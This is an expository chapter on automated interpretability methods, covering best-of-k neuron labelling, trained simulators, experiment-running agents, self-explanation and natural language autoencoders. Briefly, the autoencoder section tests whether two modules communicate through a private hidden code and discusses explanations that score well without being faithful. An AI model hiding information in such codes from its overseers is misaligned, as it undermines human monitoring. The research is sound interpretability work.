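A researcher can get better labels without switching to a stronger interpreter. The same model can write many descriptions of a feature, and the researcher can keep the best one. The model can also be trained on descriptions that scored well, or test candidate descriptions on the subject model before it answers. Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, combined the first two methods to label every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B.

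### Many candidates, one winner

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different descriptions. In *best-of-k selection*, the interpreter writes $k$ descriptions, a scorer grades each one, and the researcher keeps the highest-graded one. Choi and colleagues got more variety by changing the prompt each time. Each prompt held between 10 and 20 of the neuron's strongest passages and one solved example from a pool of 19.

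The passages that most strongly activate neuron 8883 in layer 31, for example, include a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a software bug report, and text in Russian and Italian. Here are five candidate descriptions, shortened, with their simulation scores.

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| Delimited terms, mostly technical | 0.04 |
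| Stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |

The passages share little except a few letters, and only one description in five mentioned them. A single description chosen at random would score about 0.25 on average.

If each attempt independently has a chance $p$ of finding the pattern, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts finds it is

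$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.1$, the chance of at least one success is 10% for one attempt, 41% for five, 93% for 25 and 99.5% for 50, so most of the benefit comes early. Choi and colleagues saw a similar flattening over 2,000 neurons. The average score of the best description approached a ceiling along a power law, and a curve fitted to the first 25 attempts correctly predicted the scores for up to 50.

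Variety among the candidate descriptions seems to matter more than the quality of any one of them. Chain of thought lowered the scores, and Choi and colleagues suspect that it made the candidates more alike. They also found that one solved example in the prompt worked better than several, whereas Puri and colleagues got better descriptions with five. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the extra examples lowered the score even when the interpreter wrote only one description, so lack of variety can't fully explain their effect.

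The highest of 25 scores is also partly luck, since some descriptions happen to suit the passages used to grade them. Choi and colleagues therefore divided their text, a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens from the web, into three equal parts. They gave the interpreter passages from the first part, used the scorer to pick the best description on the second, and checked that description on the third. On 100 random neurons, the selected descriptions scored only 0.04 lower on the third part than on the second.

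### A judge cheap enough to use 23 million times

Choi and colleagues had nearly 23 million descriptions to grade, because they had 458,752 neurons, two ends per neuron and 25 candidates for each end. Even the all-at-once version of Bills and colleagues' simulation was too slow, because it needed a large model and a long prompt. Choi and colleagues instead trained Llama 3.1 8B as a simulator. It takes a description and a passage, and outputs a whole number from 0 to 10 at each token.

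Choi and colleagues trained their simulator in two stages because they didn't yet have accurate descriptions, which would have been the ideal training data. The first simulator learned from about 105,000 passages, each paired with a randomly chosen candidate description and the neuron's true activations. They used it to rank the candidate descriptions for 2,000 new neurons, then trained the final simulator on the top-ranked ones.

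Labelling the whole network took 50.8 billion input tokens and 0.6 billion output tokens, for which OpenAI charged $15,951. That is twice the usual price of GPT-4o mini, presumably because the interpreter was a customised version. The simulator ran for 2,891 hours on A100 GPUs, which cost $5,174. The total was $21,125, or 4.6 cents per neuron, of which 3.5 cents went on writing 50 candidate descriptions and 1.1 cents on grading them.

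Grading descriptions usually costs more than writing them, but here it took only a quarter of the budget, because grading each candidate on 25 passages used less than half a second of GPU time. Writing the candidates is affordable only with a cheap interpreter. At the late-2026 prices given earlier, the same number of tokens would cost about $5,400 with GPT-6 Luna and $430,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

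### Are the winners better for people, or only for the judge?

Choi and colleagues compared their labels with those of a human expert, who was one of the paper's authors and the best of four people they tried. The expert described 100 neurons using the same pool of passages and could see the simulator's score for each draft. For each neuron, the researchers picked the human description and the automatic one that scored best on the second part of the text, then compared the two on the third.

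| Simulator | Automatic | Human | Neurons where automatic scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The expert wrote three drafts per neuron on average, while the interpreter had 25 attempts. The result shows that this pipeline can produce descriptions with higher simulation scores than a careful person's, but not that GPT-4o mini understands the neurons better.

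The table includes its second row because of a risk that Choi and colleagues point out. They trained the simulator to predict what neurons do, not what a human reader would expect from the description. Suppose the interpreter tends to write "specific terms" when a neuron responds to capital letters. A simulator trained on enough of these pairs could learn to predict capitals whenever the description is "specific terms". The label would then score well without helping a person understand the neuron, and best-of-25 selection would favour it over a plainer one.

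With the untrained simulator, the automatic labels still led by 0.04, so wording that helps only the trained simulator can't explain all of their advantage. But this evidence is weaker (p = 0.02, compared with 0.000000004 for the trained simulator), and the untrained simulator may also interpret descriptions differently from a person. Choi and colleagues suggest training future simulators on the activations that people would predict from a description.

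Even a real difference in score may not matter to a reader. For one neuron, the automatic label was technical terms related to reinforcement learning, such as "off-policy", "learning" and "confidence rate". The expert's label also described terms related to reinforcement learning, but gave different examples. The automatic label scored 0.83 and the expert's 0.74, a larger gap than the automatic labels' average lead over the expert's. Yet most people would use the two labels in the same way.

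Choosing the highest-scoring label also strengthens any bias in the test. Of the 25 passages used to choose each label, 20 were the ones that activated the neuron most strongly and 5 were random. Choi and colleagues included the random passages to penalise broad labels, but this mix penalises them only lightly because it has no moderately active passages, unless one turns up among the random five. This may be why Puri and colleagues found that the highest-scoring labels in this collection were no purer than the rest.

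The missing middle range matters when people use the labels. Choi and colleagues noticed that the neurons with the most influence on a particular answer often had activations below the range their labels describe. Later users have largely had to trust the labels. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), which uses the labels to study how the model handles ethical questions, notes that nobody checked the individual descriptions on its prompts. The paper also uses titles that a language model wrote for groups of neurons, and no one scored those titles against any neuron's activations.

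Raising $k$ can't improve a label in ways the score doesn't measure. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that makes Llama more likely to say "John", whether the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Transluce's label for that neuron doesn't mention John. The simulator graded labels only on when the neuron is active, so a candidate that mentioned the name wouldn't have scored higher for it.

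### Training on the winners

Best-of-k selection has to start again for every feature. *Distillation* avoids some of this work by training a model to write the winning kind of description at the first attempt. Choi and colleagues did this twice:

1. GPT-4o mini wrote 50 descriptions for each end of 2,000 neurons. They trained GPT-4o mini on the best of each 50.
2. The trained GPT-4o mini wrote 25 descriptions for each end of every neuron. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the best of each 25 for 8,000 neurons.

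The first round helped a good deal. Choi and colleagues estimate that the original GPT-4o mini would need 150 attempts to match what the trained version achieves in 50. The second round added a little more, and the small Llama ended up slightly better than the closed model used to train it.

Llama's lead is evidence that describing neurons doesn't require a large model, at least when the examples are the strongest passages and the goal is a high simulation score. But Llama, though open-weight, learned from a closed model's output, and the experiment doesn't show how well it would have done learning only from its own best attempts. Testing this would help anyone who can't send data to OpenAI or whose contract restricts how they use a closed model's output.

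The first round of training data needed 200,000 candidates. These would have cost only a little over $100, assuming the full run's token counts and grading speed and GPT-4o mini's ordinary price, and not including the training itself. Choi and colleagues still published GPT-4o mini's labels, although Llama could have written slightly better ones, because OpenAI's service could produce descriptions faster than their own GPUs.

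A model trained this way also learns to write the kind of labels the judge scores highly. If the simulator gives high scores to labels that cover only the strongest activations, the trained interpreter will write such labels from its first attempt, and sampling more of them won't restore the variety that training removed. Before using a distilled interpreter, a researcher should compare its labels with the original model's on a test not used in training.

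### Letting the interpreter run experiments

All of these candidate descriptions came from the same kind of evidence, passages on which the feature is active. An interpreter that can run experiments could also look for exceptions. For example, if a feature responds to "can't", the interpreter could write a sentence with "won't" and measure the feature's activation.

In 2023, Bills and colleagues asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples to a description, ran these through GPT-2 XL, and had GPT-4 revise the description based on the resulting activations. The revisions raised the scores.

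MAIA, a 2024 agent from a project led by Tamar Rott Shaham and Sarah Schwettmann, extended this single revision into a longer investigation. Atkinson and Feucht explain that MAIA gives GPT-4V, a closed model that could read images, a question such as what a given neuron responds to. GPT-4V can then create or edit pictures, look at the resulting activations and plan another experiment. For instance, if a neuron seemed to respond to dogs on grass, the agent could remove the grass and check whether the activation changed.

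An interpreter can also get counterexamples from existing text. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) search for inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones, and use these hard negatives to show where a description is too broad. They also split each description into components, so that separate phrases can cover a feature's different meanings, and refine the description through a branching series of revisions. Both the new format and the revisions improved the descriptions, and testing with hard negatives revealed biases in earlier methods.

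In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to features that seemed to track reasoning. They inserted the tokens associated with a feature into other text to see whether those alone would activate it, and had a language model look for further counterexamples. None of the features they analysed turned out to be a genuine reasoning feature. Here, the experiments improved the labels by showing that the plausible first versions were wrong.

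### SAGE: propose, test, revise

In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that describes SAE features by following a fixed cycle. GPT-5 receives the ten passages from Neuronpedia that activate the feature most strongly and writes four hypotheses, at least one of them about what should not activate it. It then writes a test sentence for each hypothesis, and the software runs the sentence through the subject model and returns the feature's activation. GPT-5 can accept, reject or revise the hypothesis, or keep it and try a different sentence. At the end it reviews the evidence, requests more tests if there are gaps, and combines the accepted hypotheses into a description.

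Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's ordinary one-pass method. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same examples, so the comparison isolates the value of SAGE's extra work better than most. It covers 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three subject models. The table shows averages over the layers. "Generation" is the share of newly written sentences that activate the feature to at least half the highest level in its ten examples. "Simulation" is the usual correlation, measured on passages with high, medium and low activations.

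| Subject model | Generation, one pass | Generation, SAGE | Simulation, one pass | Simulation, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE's generation score averaged 0.59 over all 12 layers, nearly double the other method's 0.30. The figure for any one layer is unreliable because it comes from only ten features, and that includes the largest gain (from 0.12 to 0.67 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b). But SAGE scored higher in all 12 layers, which would happen by chance about once in 4,000 times if the two methods were equally good.

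Part of that gain comes from the choice of test, because SAGE writes sentences and keeps the hypotheses whose sentences activate the feature, which is the same criterion the generation test uses. Generation tests also favour narrow labels. Simulation scores are a better check for this, since a label that is too narrow should predict the activations less well. These scores rose from 0.64 to 0.71 on average and didn't fall in any layer, so the experiments seem to have made the labels more specific without losing much coverage.

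The contraction example comes from this study. Neuronpedia labeled a Qwen3-4B feature as English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", got zero activation from both, and narrowed the label to "can't". For a Gemma feature about locks in multithreaded code, it tested the sentence "He turned the lock on the door" and found that ordinary locks don't activate the feature.

The final labels can be hard to read. One uses the phrase "vowel+m hierarchy" to describe a feature that detects word pieces ending in "m", and others mention "spillover" and "negative controls". Another says that a feature responds to "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but not to "Ingolstadt", "Amsterdam" or "hamster". This label is exact about the words SAGE tried, but it doesn't help a reader much in predicting whether the feature will respond to a new word. A reader might predict better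 from a label that said "mst" in the middle of a word and warned that there are exceptions.

SAGE uses about 26,500 tokens per turn, and one feature can take several turns. One turn uses as many tokens as 27 descriptions with EleutherAI's prompt, and two turns use about as many as Choi and colleagues' 25 candidate descriptions for one end of a neuron. With Astra, a turn would cost at least 21 cents. Starting with more hypotheses helps little. Going from 5 to 10 raised the simulation score from 0.648 to 0.664, and going from 10 to 15 raised it only to 0.667 while using 19% more tokens per turn.

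Experiments are therefore a poor way to label millions of features, but they are practical for the few dozen that an investigation depends on. Researchers can also sample candidate descriptions before running experiments. An agent that starts with the best of 25 candidates should waste fewer turns on hypotheses that could have been ruled out using existing text.

Some neurons need more than one description. *NeuronScope* divides a neuron's strongly activating passages into groups, one for each concept, and uses several agents to write a separate description for each group. SAGE can get a similar result by accepting more than one hypothesis. Best-of-k selection keeps only one candidate, so a label for the most common meaning will usually be chosen over one for a rarer meaning, even if both are correct.

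### Goodfire's neuron descriptions

The most ambitious use of such agents is in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which the interpretability company Goodfire published in November. Research agents experimented on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote descriptions of them. Nick Cammarata, a co-author, built the first version of the 2023 revisions at OpenAI, according to the credits in Bills and colleagues' paper.

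Tigges and colleagues then gave the descriptions to a judge model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage when the alternative was random text. Random text makes this an easy test. One of Goodfire's neurons responds to Colorado and, more rarely, to tornadoes. Random passages seldom mention any American state, so a judge given the label "western US states" would also reject nearly all of them. A label that left out the tornadoes would score almost as well as one that included them, because tornadoes are rare even among the active passages. Passages about Utah and about storms in Kansas would be a much better test.

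An accuracy of 95% can also mean many false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron fires in 1% of passages and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both active and inactive passages. Among 10,000 passages, it would accept 95 of the 100 active ones and 495 of the 9,900 inactive ones. Only 16% of the passages it accepted would activate the neuron.

The second test is harder to pass with a vague label. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which makes the subject model worse at predicting text, and then replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description. If $L$ is the model's prediction error, the result can be written as

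$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

where $L_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the error when as much of the damage as possible is undone. The descriptions recovered 73%. Unlike a correlation, this measure gives more weight to mistakes that affect what the subject model does. A simulator that fires on the wrong tokens can add damage of its own, so an overly broad label should lower the score.

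The 73% applies only where the neuron is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues justify this restriction by showing that weak activations matter little in their subject model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks raised the prediction error by 2.9%.

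Other models seem to rely more on their weaker activations. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open-weight models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% and the largest 21.5%, compared with 7.8% for Goodfire's model. The Gemma 3 models use all their blocks for every token. A description that covers only strong activations would therefore leave out more of what matters in Gemma than in Qwen.

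In a third test, a model used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons. It doesn't show that the descriptions are complete, since text about Colorado could make a neuron fire that strongly without revealing that it also responds to tornadoes.

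The neurons may also have become easier to describe. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of neuron ends in Qwen3-32B have one main job, whereas the 2023 OpenAI project found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits both better tools and more modern networks. Comparing Goodfire's scores with the 2023 ones therefore doesn't show how much the experiments helped. Measuring that would require one-pass descriptions of the same Qwen neurons, written by the same model and graded on the same passages.

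## Can an interpreter read the feature itself instead of examples?

A language model can process an SAE feature's decoder direction much as it processes a word. A researcher can therefore put the vector into a prompt and ask the model what it means, without providing examples of text that activates the feature.

Outsiders can give a feature's vector directly to an interpreter only if the interpreter is an open-weight model, while a laboratory can also do this with its own closed models. The interpreter must also be able to use the vector. A direction that represents Portuguese in Gemma is an arbitrary list of numbers in Qwen, and may have the wrong length. The interpreter is therefore usually a copy of the subject model or a closely related model.

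### Asking an untrained model

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, prompt a model to describe its own activations in words. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues applied the idea to SAE features in *Self-explaining SAE features* (2024). They gave the model a prompt like "What does X mean?", replaced the residual stream at X with the feature's decoder direction times a scale, and had the model answer. This takes little compute because the only model to run is the one being studied, which might be Gemma 2B instead of GPT-4. The resulting descriptions also have different errors from labels written from examples, so *Self-explaining SAE features* suggests reading both.

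The vector's scale is hard to choose because the best value differs from feature to feature, and a slightly wrong value can produce a fluent description unrelated to the vector. Later researchers have mostly trained the interpreter instead.

### Does a model describe its own features best?

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested what they call the privileged access hypothesis. It holds that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. Their subject was Llama 3.1 8B, with an SAE of 131,000 features per layer. They inserted each feature's vector $v$ into the interpreter's input in place of a word and trained the interpreter to write the feature's Neuronpedia label $E$, by minimising

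$$-\log p(E \mid \Pi_\ell v,\, \ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the layer and $\Pi_\ell$ is a matrix that converts the vector to the interpreter's size. An interpreter with vectors of the same size as the subject's doesn't need the matrix. For Llama 3.1 70B, Li and colleagues tried both a random starting matrix and one already trained to turn the small model's activations into the large model's.

The table gives results for 1,550 features that were not in the interpreters' training data. GPT-4.1 mini rated how closely each description matched the Neuronpedia label. The simulation scores are correlations multiplied by 100. The last column is for whole activations, which none of the interpreters were trained on.

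| Interpreter | Match with label | Simulation, SAE features | Simulation, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained matrix | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random matrix | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B, best of five scales | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
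| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Neuronpedia's label | 100 | 43.3 | – |

The subject model beat Qwen on every measure, and by a wide margin on whole activations. The 70B Llama did no better than the subject model, despite being almost nine times as large. With the trained matrix, it matched the subject model on SAE features under simulation but still did much worse on whole activations.

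The table supports something weaker than the self-knowledge that "privileged access" may suggest. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model, described Llama 3.1's features as well as Llama 3.1 did. Having activations similar to the target model's seems to help, and Li and colleagues found that this similarity correlated with better descriptions.

Qwen was the better interpreter on two related tasks with Qwen3 8B as the subject, which is evidence against Llama simply being easier to train for this work. In one task, the interpreter predicts how the subject's answer changes when a researcher swaps in activations from another prompt. Qwen was exactly right 64% of the time and Llama 54%. In the other, it predicts the effect of removing a hint from the prompt, and Qwen scored 83% to Llama's 58%.

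The trained interpreter's descriptions scored slightly higher in simulation than the labels it had learned from, some of which were poor. Li and colleagues read 100 descriptions that the judge had given a zero. Noisy or wrong Neuronpedia labels accounted for about 44% of them, and just over a quarter were real mistakes by the interpreter. For example, one feature was active on phrases like "rather than" and "not". Its Neuronpedia label was about technical terms for computational processes, while the trained interpreter's description was "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts".

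Llama also needed little data to learn to describe its own features. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, 0.8% of the total, it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own final scores. A closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore write the roughly 32,000 training labels, for about $280 at the price given earlier, and a trained copy of the open-weight subject model could describe the remaining features.

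### Training one added vector

Fine-tuning changes the interpreter, so it is no longer quite the model whose features it describes. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, left the model untouched and trained only a small adapter that prepares the vector $h$ before it goes in:

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, the adapter has 4,097 trainable numbers, one for the scale $\alpha$ and 4,096 for the vector $b$. On features held out of training, adding $b$ accounts for about 85% of the loss reduction achieved by the best adapter, which is larger. Since $b$ is the same for every feature, it can't carry information about any one of them. Most of the improvement probably comes from showing the model what kind of answer to write.

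The table compares descriptions of features from two SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, one from Goodfire and one from the Llama Scope collection. The success rate is the percentage of texts written from a description that activate the feature at all. The detection score is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

| Source of the description | Success, Goodfire | Success, Llama Scope | Detection, Llama Scope |
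|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained self-explanation | 36.4 | 30.1 | 0.58 |
| Existing example-based label | 50.8 | 36.6 | 0.72 |
| Best of that label and five paraphrases | 56.1 | 41.1 | 0.71 |
| Adapter trained on Goodfire labels | 59.2 | 47.6 | 0.68 |
| Adapter trained on Wikipedia topics | 47.0 | 39.3 | 0.52 |

The Goodfire adapter has the highest success rate on both SAEs, but its lead over the existing labels is partly due to selection. Pepper and colleagues generated six descriptions per feature, at different scales, and kept the best. Selecting among paraphrases of the existing labels in the same way removes roughly half of the adapter's lead. The adapter also scores lower on detection than the existing labels, so its descriptions may be narrower rather than better overall. A larger adapter trained on Llama Scope labels tied with the existing labels on detection, at 0.72, but had a lower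 success rate of 44.6%. For Llama 3.3 70B, Pepper and colleagues report success rates of 70% for the adapter and 50% for its training labels.

Pepper and colleagues trained the Wikipedia adapter on activations from prompts like "Tell me about [topic]", paired with descriptions of the topic. The training data included no SAE features or labels written from examples. The adapter's labels still scored higher than the existing Llama Scope labels on success rate, though not on detection. This is good evidence that a decoder direction contains readable information about its feature, and that the interpreter isn't just imitating labels written from examples.

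### SAEVerbalizer and the trouble with agreement

*SAEVerbalizer* adds the decoder direction $d$ to the residual stream at several tokens of a fixed prompt:

$$h'_s = h_s + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

Here $h_s$ is the existing vector at token $s$, $\bar{n}$ is the average length of those vectors, and $\alpha$ is normally 0.2, so the added vector is a fifth of the average length. Training updates only the layers after this point, which preserves the space in which the direction has its meaning. Training also largely solves the problem of scale, since results hardly changed for values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1 and fell sharply only at 0.01.

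The training labels came from Neuronpedia, and a language model kept only those that were specific and well supported by coherent examples. In the test, another model judged whether each new description agreed with the Neuronpedia label. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that agreed for three sets of unseen features. The standard set met the same quality criteria as the training labels, and the other two met stricter criteria. SAE training prioritizes low-numbered features, which are probably broader and more common than others.

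| Interpreter and layer | Training labels | Standard set | Strict set | Strict set, low-numbered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 16 | 48,000 | 52.3 | 56.1 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 53 | 24,000 | 26.7 | 24.5 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 9 | 24,000 | 37.6 | 39.4 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 7 | 24,000 | 17.6 | 14.7 | 35.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 22 | 48,000 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 16, untrained | 0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

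Agreement is much lower for the smaller models and the later layers. Each interpreter described its own model's features, so the 1B model's low agreement may mean that it is a poor interpreter or that its features are hard to describe. Another experiment used a matrix to convert the 1B model's directions into the 27B model's space so that the 27B interpreter could describe them. Agreement on the standard set rose only from 17.6% to 18.2%, so a weak interpreter is unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless the conversion lost much of the information.

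These rates measure agreement with reference labels that may be wrong. The training labels and the test references both come from the example-based method, so an interpreter that learned to repeat that method's mistakes would score higher than one that corrected them. If the reference for the buffer feature mentioned only things that separate or protect, a description that added "Buffy" could count as a disagreement. One feature in *SAEVerbalizer* is most active on the word "forever" in many contexts. Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained interpreter wrote "forever", which is more specific and fits the examples better. The quality filter also removed features whose examples show no clear pattern, where another source of evidence would be most useful.

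Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the references. When the researchers added two directions at once, one for river names and one for overflowing, the interpreter wrote "river overflow". It must have used the vectors, since it had no other information about the features. But the researchers selected this example, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

### SAEExplainer: activations as the training signal

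*SAEExplainer*, by He and colleagues, also starts from Neuronpedia labels, but then trains the interpreter on what actually activates the feature:

1. The interpreter learns the task from labels written by GPT-4o mini.
2. It writes several candidate descriptions for each of a new set of features. Another language model writes texts to fit each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces.
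3. The software pairs the best candidate, $e_w$, with a plausible failure, $e_l$. The failure is normally the best of the candidates that scored clearly lower.
4. The interpreter trains on these pairs, and the improved version repeats steps 2 to 4 once.

The training in step 4 is *direct preference optimisation*, which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(e_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(e_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_l)}\right)$$

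where $\pi$ is the probability that the interpreter gives a description, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability at the start of the round, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the interpreter may drift. The loss falls as the better description becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

For one feature of Llama 3.1 8B, the interpreter's first description was "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from it activated the feature. After the first round of preference training, the description mentioned shipbuilding and the fates of ship classes, and 80% of the texts activated the feature. After the second round, the description mentioned the building, commissioning and cancellation of Royal Navy ships, and all of the texts activated the feature.

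The table compares the finished interpreters with whichever of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on each measure. The input score separately measures how accurately a description captures the text that activates the feature.

| Subject model and layer | Generation, best closed | Generation, trained | Input, best closed | Input, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, earlier | 40.0 | 46.1 | 77.0 | 77.3 |
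| Gemma 2 9B, later | 49.4 | 54.5 | 86.3 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, earlier | 55.7 | 58.4 | 63.3 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, later | 49.7 | 52.3 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, earlier | 44.4 | 53.6 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, later | 18.8 | 26.6 | 46.7 | 51.0 |

The trained interpreters lead by 3 to 9 points on generation, a measure close to what their training rewards. On the input score, they are level with the closed models or slightly behind in three of the six layers, and ahead by 4 to 9 points in the others. Reading vectors doesn't guarantee good labels, since Activation Oracles, open-weight models trained to answer all kinds of questions about activations, scored below GPT-4o mini on generation in every layer. The trained interpreters' lead seems to come from preference training, because the interpreter was weakest on every measure when He and colleagues stopped training after step 1.

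The reward counts only the strongest activation, so a description can list several specific things and score well if one of them is right. This weakness also affects the Dart example described earlier. Besides Dart and its core library, the winning label named a file from the Flutter toolkit, a class called "Zone" and two programming concepts. The test sentence included nearly all of them, so its high activation doesn't show which ones matter. Still, the labels do distinguish between features, with a collision rate of 3.7%, against 6.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

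### Descriptions from weights and circuits

Some features can be described without an interpreter. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, WeightLens, for features from *transcoders*. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to compute an MLP block's output from the block's input. Each feature has an encoder vector, which sets what the feature responds to, and a decoder vector.

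WeightLens compares a feature's encoder vector with the vector for every token in the vocabulary and keeps the unusually strong matches. It also adds tokens from earlier-layer features that have unusually strong connections to this one. The strength of a connection is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. Finally, WeightLens runs each candidate token through the subject model and drops those that don't activate the feature, which leaves a list of words.

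In a test on about 250 features per layer, these lists matched or beat example-based descriptions on clarity and responsiveness but had lower purity. They work only for features that respond to a token regardless of context, which made up 59% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 33% in Gemma 2 2B and 25% in Llama 3.2 1B. A feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" would get no description, because "stop" alone wouldn't activate it.

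CircuitLens, from the same paper, handles features that depend on context. It traces which earlier tokens contributed to an activation through the model's attention heads, hides the other tokens, and groups the examples by the parts of the network involved. A language model then describes each group and combines the descriptions. The activating words of one Gemma 2 2B feature had no clear common theme, but the contributing tokens included "the", "this" and "former", which pointed back to things the text had already mentioned. The interpreter still reads text, so it can be a closed model.

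### Translating a whole activation

At any one token, many features contribute to the residual stream. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe Anthropic's method for putting the whole vector into words. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) has two modules, both built from copies of the subject model. The verbalizer $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the reconstructor $R$ turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the average error

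$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

Anthropic reports the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always predicts the average activation and 1 if its reconstructions are perfect. The verbalizer and reconstructor first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation, which brings the fraction to 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for texts that allow a good reconstruction. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

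Nothing in this objective requires the text to be true or even readable, so the independent checks matter more than the reconstruction score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran several:

- **Changing the output.** Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the NLA text suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model. About half the time, the model switched to the new rhyme.
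- **Training data.** An early version of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian. The NLA texts mentioned Russian well before the answer began. The researchers then found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.
- **Attribution graphs.** Opus 4.6 reported 491 as the answer to a sum although a rigged tool had returned 492. The NLA texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and a graph of its SAE features agreed.
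- **Hidden codes.** Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French reduced the reconstruction only slightly, so the two modules weren't relying on a private code.

These checks support the general themes of the texts but not every detail, and the details were wrong more often than the themes. For a passage on Korean royal records, for example, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Such false claims were common, and their rate stayed about the same during training even as reconstruction improved. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

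In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the reconstruction objective itself is the problem. A good reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but the text can still describe the activation wrongly. A library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also separates reconstruction from faithfulness and assesses faithfulness one claim at a time. Some of its tests use stories built from templates, so the researchers know exactly what each activation contains.

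Later tests on Qwen3 8B give the argument some support. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that all their measures of usefulness improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the texts became worse at revealing how the model solved maths problems and when a book was written.

The texts can still contain information that is hard to get otherwise. Qwen was usually better at naming a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or a book's period from NLA texts than from the original passage. But Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which NLAs were no more useful than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

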